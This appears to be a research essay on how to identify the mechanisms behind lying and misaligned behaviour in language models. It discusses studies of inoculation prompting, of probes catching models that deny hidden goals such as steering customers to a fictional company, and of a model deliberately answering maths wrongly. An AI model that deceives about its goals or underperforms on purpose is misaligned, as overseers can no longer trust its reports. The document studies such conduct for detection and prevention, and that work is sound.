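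A model trained on its own answers gave no misaligned answers when the prompt asked for correct trivia answers instead. This is relevant to comparisons with reinforcement learning, where models also learn from their own outputs. But the result did not hold for every model, and the original prompt still triggered misaligned answers.

Wording alone does not explain why some prompts have this effect. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, using the malicious-assistant prompt each time. The smaller inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without such a prompt and 48.1% of the time with it. Some of that increase might come from the prompt itself, which is practically a request for bad behaviour, but less direct prompts also raised the rate.

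Kwon and colleagues recorded the activations just before each model began its answer and compared them with the average activations for its training prompts. The more similar the two sets of activations were, the more often the behaviour returned. The rank correlation was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. In models that had learned to write in capital letters, similarity of text did not help predict the behaviour's return, while similarity of activations gave correlations of at least 0.90. These correlations come from one family of models and don't show that similar activations cause the behaviour to return.

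The work of Kwon and colleagues shows how training history can guide a search for the present mechanism. Everything that made the models respond to these prompts was in their weights, but the researchers needed the training prompts to know which activations to compare. Someone with only the finished model might never have tried the right comparison.

Developers can try to make the trigger something no user would type. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to tie the behaviour to an invented token. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the token with ordinary English words often still produced the behaviour. In the terms of the invented example, the gate may open for many prompts besides the original order.

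### The same denial, true and false

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", meaning statements that a model makes while believing they are false. Their training set contained 163,016 transcripts in which the conversation or common knowledge showed whether a statement was false. They then tested the probes on models that deny having hidden goals, where the transcript doesn't show whether the denial is false.

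One model, called bird-labs, had learned to steer customers who asked about graphics processors towards a fictional cloud company, and to deny doing so. Another model, trained differently, gave the same denial, which was true because it did not have this goal. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe separated bird-labs's lies from the other model's true denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the true denials.

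A further test on bird-labs alone makes it less likely that the probe had picked up some other difference between the two models. The prompt for bird-labs includes the customer's plan, either enterprise or free, and the model had learned to pursue the goal only with enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared its denials of this goal with its honest denials of other goals. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 on the enterprise plan and 0.745 on the free plan. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe flagged 94% of the denials of this goal on the enterprise plan and 2% on the free plan.

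The two comparisons fit the screening-off equation well. The two models are asked the same question but differ in their present state, while the comparison between the two plans keeps the weights and training history the same and changes only the input. Training explains why bird-labs responds to the customer's plan, but the history alone is not enough to tell whether a particular denial is a lie.

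Training history can also be a poor guide to a model's present state. Another of the models had learned to answer maths questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, and to deny doing so. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept that training can establish what a model believes, so they counted its denials as lies. Yet the probe separated these from honest denials with an AUROC of only 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the preceding turn contained one of the model's own wrong answers.

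Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model does not necessarily believe it has the hidden goal until it sees an example. There are other explanations. Before applying the probe, the researchers had removed the model's reasoning, which usually mentioned its training to underperform. The wrong answer also made the denial more like the lies in the probe's training set, because the denial now contradicted something in the transcript. Whichever explanation is right, a record that training instilled a goal does not guarantee that the model represents the goal whenever someone asks about it.

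### Purpose and malfunction are not predictions

In each of these experiments, history matters through the traces it left in the model's present state. A selected-effect theorist can accept this, because claims about purpose and malfunction are not predictions. Two developers could know a model's complete state, agree on the probability of every report, and still disagree about whether a false report is a malfunction. Examining the state more closely would not settle the disagreement, since a file assembled by chance could have the same state and no selected functions.

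Such a disagreement can affect what developers should do. If a component produces false reports because a lenient grader rewarded them, developers should replace the grader before they train another model. If a component for obeying orders has acted without an order, replacing the grader may do nothing, and they should find out what activated the component. But both recommendations depend on causes, which developers can describe without mentioning functions. For example, they can say that the grader rewards claims it does not check without deciding whether the component's function is to produce those claims.

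The selected-effect theory adds a standard that a component can fail to meet. Biologists may need past selection to supply that standard because nobody designed the heart, but developers usually have their own. If they want accurate reports, a false report fails to meet their specification, whatever training selected for. Selected functions remain real on this view, but they are less necessary for judging failure in a designed system than in an animal.

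### Different questions about one mechanism

The study of animal behaviour offers a well-known model for using several criteria. In 1963, the biologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished four questions about why an animal behaves as it does: what causes the behaviour now, how it developed during the animal's life, how it helps the animal survive and reproduce, and how it evolved. A bird may sing in spring because longer days have changed its hormones, because it learned the song when young, because singing attracts a mate, and because its ancestors had simpler calls that evolved into song. All four answers can be true at once, and a complete answer to one question does not answer the others.

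We can ask similar questions about a false report. Its present causes include the represented test result and the deceive signal. It developed through the training updates that connected them. Its value, at least during training, was the reward it earned. Its ancestry includes earlier checkpoints and perhaps older models. The parallel is loose because a training run resembles both an animal's development and a lineage's evolution, but the questions still have different answers.

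Griffiths argues in *Function, Homology and Character Individuation* that heredity and selection produce "two overlaid patterns" in living things. A falcon can be classed with sparrows by ancestry or with other predators, including sharks, by its way of life. Griffiths also thinks biology needs both selected and causal functions, because a trait that selection favoured in the past may no longer be useful. Similarly, a component that contributed to reward during training may be useless to anyone who later uses the model.

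The best argument for pluralism is that causal role, descent and selection each support conclusions that the others don't. Causal role can indicate whether a remedy will work on a given model, but not which other models probably need it. Descent can suggest which other models to examine, but an inherited part may have changed. Selection can explain why a part appeared in a training run, but a copy of it will keep working after the conditions that selected it are gone.

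Each criterion therefore suits a different purpose:

| Purpose | Criterion to use | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a lie now | Present causal role | Whether the model represents the statement as false, and whether that helps produce the statement |
| Forecasting behaviour in new conditions | Present causal role, including triggers | Which inputs activate the mechanism, with the training history as a guide to what to test |
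| Explaining and preventing its emergence | Selection and other formative causes | Whether the mechanism still appears after training with a different grader or different prompts |
| Carrying a finding from one model to its descendants | Common descent, then present causal role | Whether the part is inherited, and whether it still has the same effects |

Detection should depend on the model's state when it makes a statement. For example, if a detector flagged all of the bird-labs model's denials as deceptive because of how the model was trained, it would be wrong whenever the model spoke to a customer on the free plan.

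Forecasting needs a wider description because it concerns untried inputs. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was 90% insecure code and the rest ordinary chat, less than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned. Asking it to put its answers in a coding template raised this to 25%. Developers who knew about the insecure code would have had a reason to try such a template.

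To prevent the behaviour, developers must change the causes that build the mechanism. Inoculation does this by changing what the training examples teach. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes a more direct method by Ward and colleagues (2026), which puts the changes learned from suspect examples into separate weights and deletes those weights before anyone uses the model. Both methods depend on knowing how training produces the behaviour. Studying the finished mechanism might show developers how to turn it off in one model, but not how to stop the next training run from building it again.

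Ancestry gives a reason to expect that a finding about one model will hold for its descendants, but doesn't guarantee it. The bluffing models described earlier kept their ancestor's representation of the truth, but a probe's old cutoff no longer worked on them. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained new probes for each of their hidden-goal models, even though they all came from the same base.

### Does pluralism avoid the question?

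If pluralists could choose a criterion after seeing the results, a critic could fairly complain that they were refusing to say whether there is one mechanism or two. A company could then say that two kinds of lie share one mechanism when it advertises a detector, and that they have different mechanisms when the detector misses one of them. To prevent this, researchers should state their purpose, and the level of description it requires, before they compare the models.

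Once researchers have chosen a purpose, the evidence determines whether the two behaviours share a mechanism. Suppose they want a remedy that blocks the deceive signal. If swaps show that this signal works the same way in both models, there is one mechanism for that purpose. If blocking the signal stops instructed lies but not the other kind, they were wrong to treat the two as one.

A more serious objection is that causal role should have priority because, once the present state is known, nothing else adds information. This seems right for predicting the behaviour of a model that already exists. History helps with that only by suggesting what the present state is, and a direct test of that state should override the suggestion if the two conflict.

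But the argument works only if there is a finished model to probe or patch. Developers choosing a grader for their next model have only a starting checkpoint and a set of possible training procedures. To learn which of those procedures tend to produce a model that lies, they have to compare the histories of earlier models.
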